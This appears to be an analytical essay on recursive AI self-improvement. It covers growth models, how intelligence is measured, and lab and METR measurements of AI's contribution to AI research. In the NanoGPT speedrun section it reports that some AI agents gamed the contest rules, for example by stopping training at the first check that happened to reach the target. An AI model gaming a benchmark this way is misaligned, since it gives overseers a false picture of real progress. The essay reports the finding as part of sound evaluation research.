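Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if infinitely many passes fit into a finite time and the gains from all the passes add up without limit. The first condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

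Suppose the first pass takes a year, the second half a year, and the nth 1/n years. Each pass is shorter than the last, but their total length still grows past any limit. If the nth pass takes 1/2^n years instead, the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, so infinitely many passes fit into one year. The last column of the table shows this second loop if no pass can take less than a week.

| Passes completed | Time needed at 1/n years | Time needed at 1/2^n years | Time needed at 1/2^n years, with a one-week minimum |
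|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | just under 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | just under 1 year | about 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 years | just under 1 year | about 19,000 years |

Any minimum time per pass, however short, rules out a singularity. But whether a loop reaches a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it runs. A loop whose nth pass takes 1/n years never reaches one, yet by its fifteenth year it completes a pass about every thirty seconds, too fast for any human observer to follow. Ord also gives the example of a loop whose nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Its capability does become infinite, but only after about a century.

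Even with a minimum time per pass, growth is faster than exponential if each pass brings a bigger percentage gain than the one before, but it stays finite at every date. Ord considers this kind of growth the default for a feedback loop that keeps strengthening, although the standard equation excludes it.

The minimum time depends on the loop. Replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, designing a better training process takes months, and an AI system can improve the software that organises its own work in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also continue. AI researchers could shorten the slower loops, for instance by making training more efficient, but probably not to zero.

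### From human speed to machine speed to a plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people would do the research, and capability would grow exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems took over, each round of improvement would take less time and growth would speed up. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability would level off as it approached a ceiling.

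Suppose each pass improves capability by 10 per cent, the first pass takes a year, and each later pass takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum time per pass, capability reaches infinity after ten years. A minimum of one week makes no difference for about 9.8 years. After that, capability rises by 10 per cent a week, or about 142-fold a year, until something else stops it. At the ten-year mark, it is roughly 90 times its starting level.

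The final plateau could come at very different levels, depending on what limits progress. Ord lists the limits of what any mind could work out, the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and possible flaws in the first AI system in the chain that could hold back all the later ones.

A shortage of training data could also limit progress. Much of what people know about a job never gets written down, so an otherwise capable system might lack the material to learn certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the potential bottlenecks but also cite an opposing argument from Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress helps systems get more out of the data they have. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage.

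### Why the start is easier to forecast than the end

Any of these limits may be hard to detect early on. In the first table, doubling research labour raises research effort by 46 per cent if labour and compute are good substitutes, and by 33 per cent if they are complements. Existing measurements are so rough that a laboratory could easily mistake one case for the other. With a million times the labour, research effort rises 250,000-fold if they are good substitutes and less than doubles if they are complements.

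Laboratories with good enough records could measure how strong the feedback is now, which affects how an acceleration starts. How far it goes depends on conditions that no laboratory has experienced, such as having a thousand researchers for every experiment, or only one essential task left for people. In the ten-year example, somebody with perfect data for the first 9.8 years could not tell from the curve whether a one-week minimum was about to take effect. They would have to study the training process to find which steps can't go any faster.

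Ord makes the more general point that no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity unless the forecaster already knows the form of the growth equation. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would stay finite at every date. Yet many people would take those first three months as a sign of a singularity.

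## Whether the prediction depends on how intelligence is measured

Ord's example of growth at 10, 20 and then 30 per cent a month makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in units, as a population can be counted in people, and nobody has such a unit. The same progress can be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, so the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially is meaningless until a forecaster chooses a scale.

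People also disagree about what the scale should measure. AI researchers mostly test what systems can do. As Ord explains, Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so on his view a model that does better only because it had more training data isn't more intelligent. Even if everyone agreed on which systems are more intelligent, they would have only a ranking, which doesn't show how much more intelligent one system is than another.

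### One chess program, three curves

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, ignoring draws. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and starts level with an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
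| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its chance of winning levels off. Ord criticises papers that contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, because the contrast may come entirely from Elo's logarithmic scale.

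### Which claims survive a change of scale

Whether growth is faster than exponential may depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a system scores 10 in the first year, then 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is faster than exponential growth because the yearly growth factor keeps rising. But the base-10 logarithm of the score, which here counts the zeros, goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

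Ord shows that a singularity on one measure is also a singularity on every "similar" measure, where two measures are similar if whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, for example, the speed of the chips becomes infinite after four years. The number of doublings reaches 1 after two years, 2 after three years and 3 after three and a half, and it also becomes infinite after four. Elo points and odds are similar in this sense, but the chance of winning isn't similar to either, because it can't go above 100 per cent.

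The prediction that intelligence will become infinite doesn't depend on the choice between a measure and its logarithm, but hardly anyone believes it literally, and no finite set of measurements can confirm it. The prediction that intelligence will grow faster than exponentially is easier to compare with data, but whether it holds depends on which of the two scales is used.

Some more practical claims don't depend on the scale. If human developers need four years to take the chess program from odds of 10 to 1 to odds of 100 to 1, and AI developers would need one, then progress over that stretch is four times faster in every column of the table. Ord gives a similar example, in which AI systems deliver a decade of human-only progress every year. He thinks this could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. The claim that an intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into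 months doesn't depend on the scale either, because it compares how long the same progress takes with and without AI researchers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which works rather like Elo ratings with benchmarks as the opponents. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to that difficulty.

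Only the gaps between capability and difficulty affect the predicted scores. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and adjusting the curves to match, would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch has to choose the zero and the unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is 15 per cent higher on this scale, but it would be 67 per cent higher if Epoch had fixed the two models at 30 and 50, so the percentage doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

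The order of the models is more trustworthy than the distances between their scores. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to a separate collection of test results and ranked 74 AI models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But a ranking based on one overall score leaves out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and his co-authors found that several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involved images, than their overall scores predicted.

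On the paper's original scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The paper also converts these scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. The conversion is exponential, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 a year, doubling it roughly every four months. The same progress therefore looks steady on the ECI but exponential when plotted as a time horizon, as with the chess program's Elo points and odds.

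### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has the advantage of a real unit, the hour, but an hour of human work doesn't always represent the same difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, mostly in software. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

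Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability at software tasks better than it reflects how long a task each system can complete. The chart's results may not extend to other kinds of work. On tasks that involve understanding video, METR found little connection between how long people take and how often AI systems succeed.

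The time horizon can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a machine stops failing, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

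A system with an infinite time horizon could do the benchmark's kind of task at any length with perfect reliability. That would be very useful, but the system might still be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from a few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Perfect reliability also wouldn't necessarily make the next AI system quicker to build, so it wouldn't by itself satisfy Ord's condition on generation time.

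In practice, the measurements stop well short of an infinite horizon. Ord puts METR's longest tasks at 16 hours of human work, while Nguyen and Fithian put them at up to 30 hours. Ord notes that METR says its current tasks can't support estimates above 16 hours. To measure much longer horizons, METR would need longer tasks and people willing to spend weeks or months on each one. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply with length among those longer tasks, so the present trend may not mean the same thing there.

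### More workers or better ones

Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of these problems because researchers can count compute. But they don't observe efficiency directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually estimate it by measuring the improvement in capability and subtracting the part they can attribute to extra training compute, so they still need some measure of capability.

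Most of the growth models track only efficiency, so they describe what Ord calls a labour explosion. He says a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Even infinite efficiency might not produce a system that outperforms people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off on problems where no such check exists.

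Tadepalli's model partly fills the gap by adding capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. That share has a fixed scale, from 0 to 100 per cent, but it can still be misleading. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If people start with half the work, successive doublings leave them with about 20, 8 and 3 per cent. The human share falls by the same proportion each time, which in this model allows research to keep accelerating. Progress appears to slow when measured by the automated share, which rises from 50 to 80, 92 and 97 per cent.

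Tadepalli also addresses the problem of units. The model contains an overall level of technology that "has no natural units", so none of its separate parameters for that level can be measured. But the conditions for an explosion depend only on ratios between growth rates that researchers can estimate, such as how fast efficiency grows compared with the research workforce. The choice of units doesn't affect Cunningham and colleagues' test either. If you halve the size of a capability point, each improvement in algorithms brings twice as many points, but each point adds half as much to research, so the strength of the loop stays the same.

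Efficiency is still hard to measure. Tadepalli's main estimate comes from the falling cost of running AI systems that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another estimate, which counts only the improvements in training that help equally at every size, puts efficiency growth at about 9 per cent a year. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the calculation. Overall, 49 per cent of the simulations exploded, but Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

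Within each task, the model still treats better work as equivalent to more work. If an AI system became better than any human at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this as doing the same task more cheaply. This assumption is more plausible for one task than for research as a whole, but it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement, a possibility some other forecasters consider important.

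### Getting better at one thing

Cunningham and colleagues draw a different distinction, between *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which make AI systems useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an AI system could get better and better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in anything else.

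Suppose algorithms double in efficiency after 6 months, then after another 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months, as in the earlier example of self-sustaining acceleration. The first doubling adds 8 points to the system's score on a test of broad skills, and the next three add 4, 2 and 1. Efficiency accelerates, but the score rises more and more slowly, and if the gains keep halving, it never rises by more than 16 points in total. Broad skills also accelerate only if improvements in algorithms keep carrying over to them.

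The carry-over could weaken. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI systems can practise these endlessly because they can check the results. Other skills may depend on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they expect it to reach other easily checked work such as mathematics and programming. They acknowledge that dividing capabilities into two kinds is a strong simplification.

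### What is left of the structural theory

These points somewhat weaken Yudkowsky's case for a steep curve, which relied on how quickly evolution had improved brains and how quickly brains had then produced knowledge. Measuring either rate requires a scale. The table of curves that tested his argument is based on the assumption that research speeds up in proportion to capability, so its scale has to be research speed. Fossil skulls show how large brains were, but nobody knows how much faster a slightly larger brain would have designed algorithms.

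Yudkowsky's more cautious prediction still holds. If AI systems take over the research and reach the next milestone sooner than people would have, progress has sped up however intelligence is measured. Yudkowsky could also reply that the growth models leave out smarter researchers, as did his own chip example. Ord's description of a labour explosion as something of a lower bound supports this reply.

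Narrow capabilities are harder for the theory to predict, because an improver that improves itself should get better at improving, but this doesn't imply that it gets better at medicine or politics. Good avoided this problem by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

Cunningham and colleagues give the best reply. A narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. That is possible, but it depends on whether such an algorithm exists and whether a system could find it by trying to raise its scores. We can't answer either question from a theory about who does the improving.

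## What measurements of AI's contribution to AI research show

AI companies now publish figures on how much their AI systems contribute to research, and outside researchers have run their own trials. These are the first direct measurements of the feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky could only reason about. The most useful figure for the growth models would be how much research effort rises when AI systems become slightly more capable. Nobody has measured this well, but Cunningham and colleagues have worked out how large this increase would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

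### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points, and their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so r is about 1. Acceleration then sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort.
2. Models trained with twice as much compute tend to score about 4.5 ECI points more. The authors assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
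3. Those 4.5 points must therefore more than double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, an elasticity of 6.5. The threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Compounding the gains point by point puts the threshold nearer 17 per cent, which doesn't change the result.

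Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close laboratories are to the threshold, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that the uplift from AI was roughly zero then. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. If each point multiplied the uplift by the same amount, the increase was about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

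| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 17% | about 1 |

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is "very likely" an overestimate. It is also correct only if total research effort rises as much as people's output, and research needs more than labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, making it four times as productive raises the total about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

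The 16-point gap is between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. This mismatch probably doesn't matter much, because a fourfold uplift would reach the threshold only if Mythos Preview were no more than about nine points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The value of r matters more. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that the gain is tenfold when every stage of making a model is counted. If research effort still triples, r is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. A fourfold uplift would pass this test, but a twofold one would still fail. So the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining holds only if the true uplift is well below what Anthropic's staff reported or algorithms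 are improving more slowly than Ho estimates.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the authors expect it to rise. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. In a note about the paper, METR researchers say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

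Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the figure from the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, which avoids relying on staff beliefs. Older studies imply that one more ECI point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a laboratory spent a fifth of its research budget this way, one point would raise research effort by 3 to 6 per cent. For one point to raise it by 15 per cent, the laboratory would have to spend at least half its budget this way.

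In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total, so we can't tell which side of the threshold OpenAI is on. But such rapid growth is a good reason to think that the feedback is getting stronger.

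### What the laboratories count

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Most figures in the table come from its *When AI builds itself*, and the company produced all of those itself.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
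| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main codebase. The first row shows who wrote this code but not how useful it was. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in the second row "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

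In the open-ended tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, and another copy of Claude decides whether each attempt succeeded. Claude also judges the test of next steps. For that test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Because the researcher's choice was known to be poor, 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 per cent is more informative, since it suggests that newer models are better at choosing the next step, a skill people still supply.

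The last row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that it rates tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26 per cent at AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

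A system at AL4 still starts from a person's instructions, but news reports sometimes make the result sound stronger. For example, the word "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* could suggest that Claude chooses what to research.

Tadepalli's model requires an estimate of how quickly the human share of research is shrinking, and the index comes closest to measuring this. But it doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because Claude's own work takes time and people have to check it.

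In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, asking how much they produced using Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true increase was somewhat lower.

By August the company had given a much lower figure for its research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic says that AI has significantly sped up its AI research, but that it doesn't yet believe the speed has doubled. This is the strongest evidence so far against a self-sustaining acceleration, partly because Anthropic has better information than any outsider. In the first table, a twofold rise gives a loop with less than a third of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

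The different figures can be consistent. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there, as we would expect from Jones's argument about weak links. Claude already reviews every proposed change too, so people may not limit the speed of code review for long.

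### Trials and surveys outside the laboratories

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The blogger Dubach gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

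The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. In February 2026 METR published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to Dubach, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for returning developers and 4 per cent for new recruits. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates still included a slowdown.

These estimates are probably too low. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reproduces METR's explanation that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part often held back tasks they wouldn't do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work AI helps with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) is considering shorter,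 more intensive experiments with higher pay.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, academics and founders. It distinguished the speed of people's work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR (2026) reports a median speed gain of 3 times and median value gains of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how it worded the question.

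The gain in value is the more relevant measure for recursive self-improvement. The survey's figures, 1.4 and 2 in the first table, imply a weak loop even before we allow for exaggeration. There are signs that respondents did exaggerate. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

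The survey also asked about other years. Looking back, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, around when METR's trial found a slowdown. They put it at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller proportional increase than in the year before. People aren't reliable judges of their own productivity, let alone of next year's, but the answers at least show that this group wasn't expecting the uplift to accelerate.

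Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and few respondents do the same work as researchers at the leading AI companies. METR recommends that those companies run similar surveys and include managers, who may have a better view of what their teams achieve.

### Agents working alone

Trials and surveys measure people who use AI. METR (2026) instead tested what AI agents can do by themselves on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants can change almost anything about the training except the hardware and the required model quality. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

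METR compared the agents with people by estimating an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agents would achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated how much work it takes people to make an improvement. Two of the most successful contributors said that six of their records had taken a total of about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were too low, and after correcting them METR settled on about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in wages, for each 1 per cent gain in training speed.

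The agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. METR then reran their solutions many times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. In the reruns, the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

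These are real improvements to code that skilled people had already worked on for almost two years. But $3,300 pays for only about 22 hours of human work, whereas all the records together took an estimated 1,650 hours. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, though many amounted to "fiddling with knobs". Some of the remaining 30 per cent exploited the rules, for example by stopping training at the first check that happened to reach the target.

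The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1 per cent improvement costs $10,000 of human labour, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The size of the improvement is more reliable, since METR measured it directly.

In METR's data on the human contributors, training became about twice as fast over the later records, while the cost of each 1 per cent improvement hardly changed. In Jones's formula, this would mean that β was close to zero and that ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, but most of them used techniques that other researchers had already developed. The estimate of β therefore depends on how the earlier research is counted, the same problem that Ho and Whitfill had with university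 research.

The contributors and the agents also used compute very differently. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. The agents usually spent 70 to 90 per cent of their budgets on experiments. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which gave the agents 32 chips to use continuously. Still, AI systems that need more experiments than human researchers do would make a shortage of compute worse. The contributors' experience with such a small model may also not apply to the largest models, where some improvements appear only at full scale.

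### Easy gains first

The agents' 1.5 per cent improvement to NanoGPT seems surprisingly small compared with another of Anthropic's results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

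Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can climb to the top. The robot does very well at first on a full tree. If people have already picked most of the tree, the robot can still find a few low apples they missed, but then has to stop.

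Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements, and an agent can find 40 of them. For each $1,000 spent, the agent finds half of what remains of those 40, while people find a tenth of all the improvements that remain.

| Budget | Improvements an agent finds alone | Improvements people find alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $4,000 | 37 or 38 | 34 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
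| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is about $4,600. If you spent the same amount on it again, it would find hardly any more improvements, so two agents aren't as good as two people. The best plan is to run the agent until another dollar spent on it would yield no more than a dollar spent on a person, which happens after about $1,900, and then pay people. By then the agent has found 29 improvements that would have cost about $3,300 in human labour.

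We can write the share of improvements still left as

s·e^(−hx − gy) + (1 − s)·e^(−hx)

where s is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and h and g are the rates at which each finds improvements. However large y becomes, it reduces only the first part. People go on finding the same fraction of what is left for each dollar, so the agent saves a fixed amount of work without making later research any faster.

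Jones's growth model describes the state of a technology with a single number, so it treats all improvements of the same size as equivalent. In the apple-picking model, progress also depends on which improvements remain. A new AI system would cause a burst of progress, and then progress would return to the human pace until the next system arrived. The overall trend could still look smooth, because companies often release new systems and people's discoveries create new openings for agents.

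A fair amount of evidence supports this pattern. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About twenty worked, and together they made training about 11 per cent more efficient, though he didn't consider them novel research. In the NanoGPT contest, two improvements from AI systems each gained about 1 per cent, while Muon, a new training method that people invented for the contest, gained 21 per cent. Other developers have since used Muon in very large models.

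But these examples show how agents handled particular problems, and most of people's contributions are small too. Another METR (2026) note calls new research a "breakthrough" only if others adopt it widely, as they did Muon. None of people's later improvements to NanoGPT gained more than 8 per cent. Agents that found enough small improvements could therefore match much of ordinary human progress, as Hanson's account of innovation would suggest.

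METR's runs also fit the model imperfectly. The older agents stopped finding improvements early, as the model predicts. The newer ones kept finding roughly the same improvement each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. Their returns per dollar fell steeply, but they didn't hit a fixed ceiling like the one in the example. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates of what an agent can contribute to a well-optimised algorithm also vary, from about a week of professional work to about a month, and both are higher than the 22 hours in the NanoGPT study.

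The model allows for self-sustaining acceleration. Each burst of progress could be larger than the last if the improvements one AI system finds produce a successor that can reach many more. Cunningham and Shetty write that progress becomes explosive if agents with twice the time horizon, as measured by METR, find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. If successive agents could instead reach 40, 50 and then 55 of the hundred improvements, the bursts would get smaller and the process would fade.

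Researchers could check which of these is happening by giving each new model the same starting code and budget. METR's results are already out of date for this purpose because, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes, they don't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The test also becomes less reliable with age, because newer models' training data may include people's later improvements. When METR started some agents from the twelfth record, it found that this had already happened.

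## How well the theories have predicted so far

People began forecasting the effects of recursive self-improvement long before anyone could measure it, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2008 Hanson complained that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's concepts on familiar cases. Richard Ngo later took up the complaint, asking for a successful prediction, as did David Thorstad, who wanted evidence strong enough to support such a strong claim.

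### Ngo asks for a prediction

Ngo and Yudkowsky began a long written conversation in 2021 by discussing recursive self-improvement. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in his early writing and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in practice.

Ngo later asked what anyone had successfully predicted with expected utility theory, another of Yudkowsky's favourite ideas. In this theory, an agent weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. The same question applies to recursion, because Yudkowsky supports both ideas mainly with evidence he already had, from natural selection and human beings.

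Yudkowsky answered that a deep theory rarely gets credit for new predictions, because people have usually already made the easy ones through shallower reasoning. Evolutionary psychology, for example, implies that people will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. Yet without evolution there would be no reason for animals to enjoy sex more than rolling down hills.

Ngo replied that deep theories usually prove useful in unexpected places. Probability theory, for example, led to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to form a bell curve, whatever is being measured. He also pointed out that very clever people have badly misjudged how well a theory fits facts they already knew. Making predictions in advance is almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

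Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but people have to act without them. Someone lost in a forest should try to work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests, but should be less confident than someone with a map.

Yudkowsky has explained why a correct theory might have few successful predictions of its own, but this doesn't answer Ngo, because an incorrect theory could also have few. If evolutionary psychology and common sense both predict that people enjoy sex, the fact that people do gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

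### Thorstad asks for stronger evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticises the idea that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

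Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they are improbable before we look at the evidence. He thinks defenders should give "many excellent reasons" to believe them, and that we should consider them unlikely until they do. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that growth eventually runs into physical limits.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that enormous increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. The chess and Go results are weak evidence, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. But he also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

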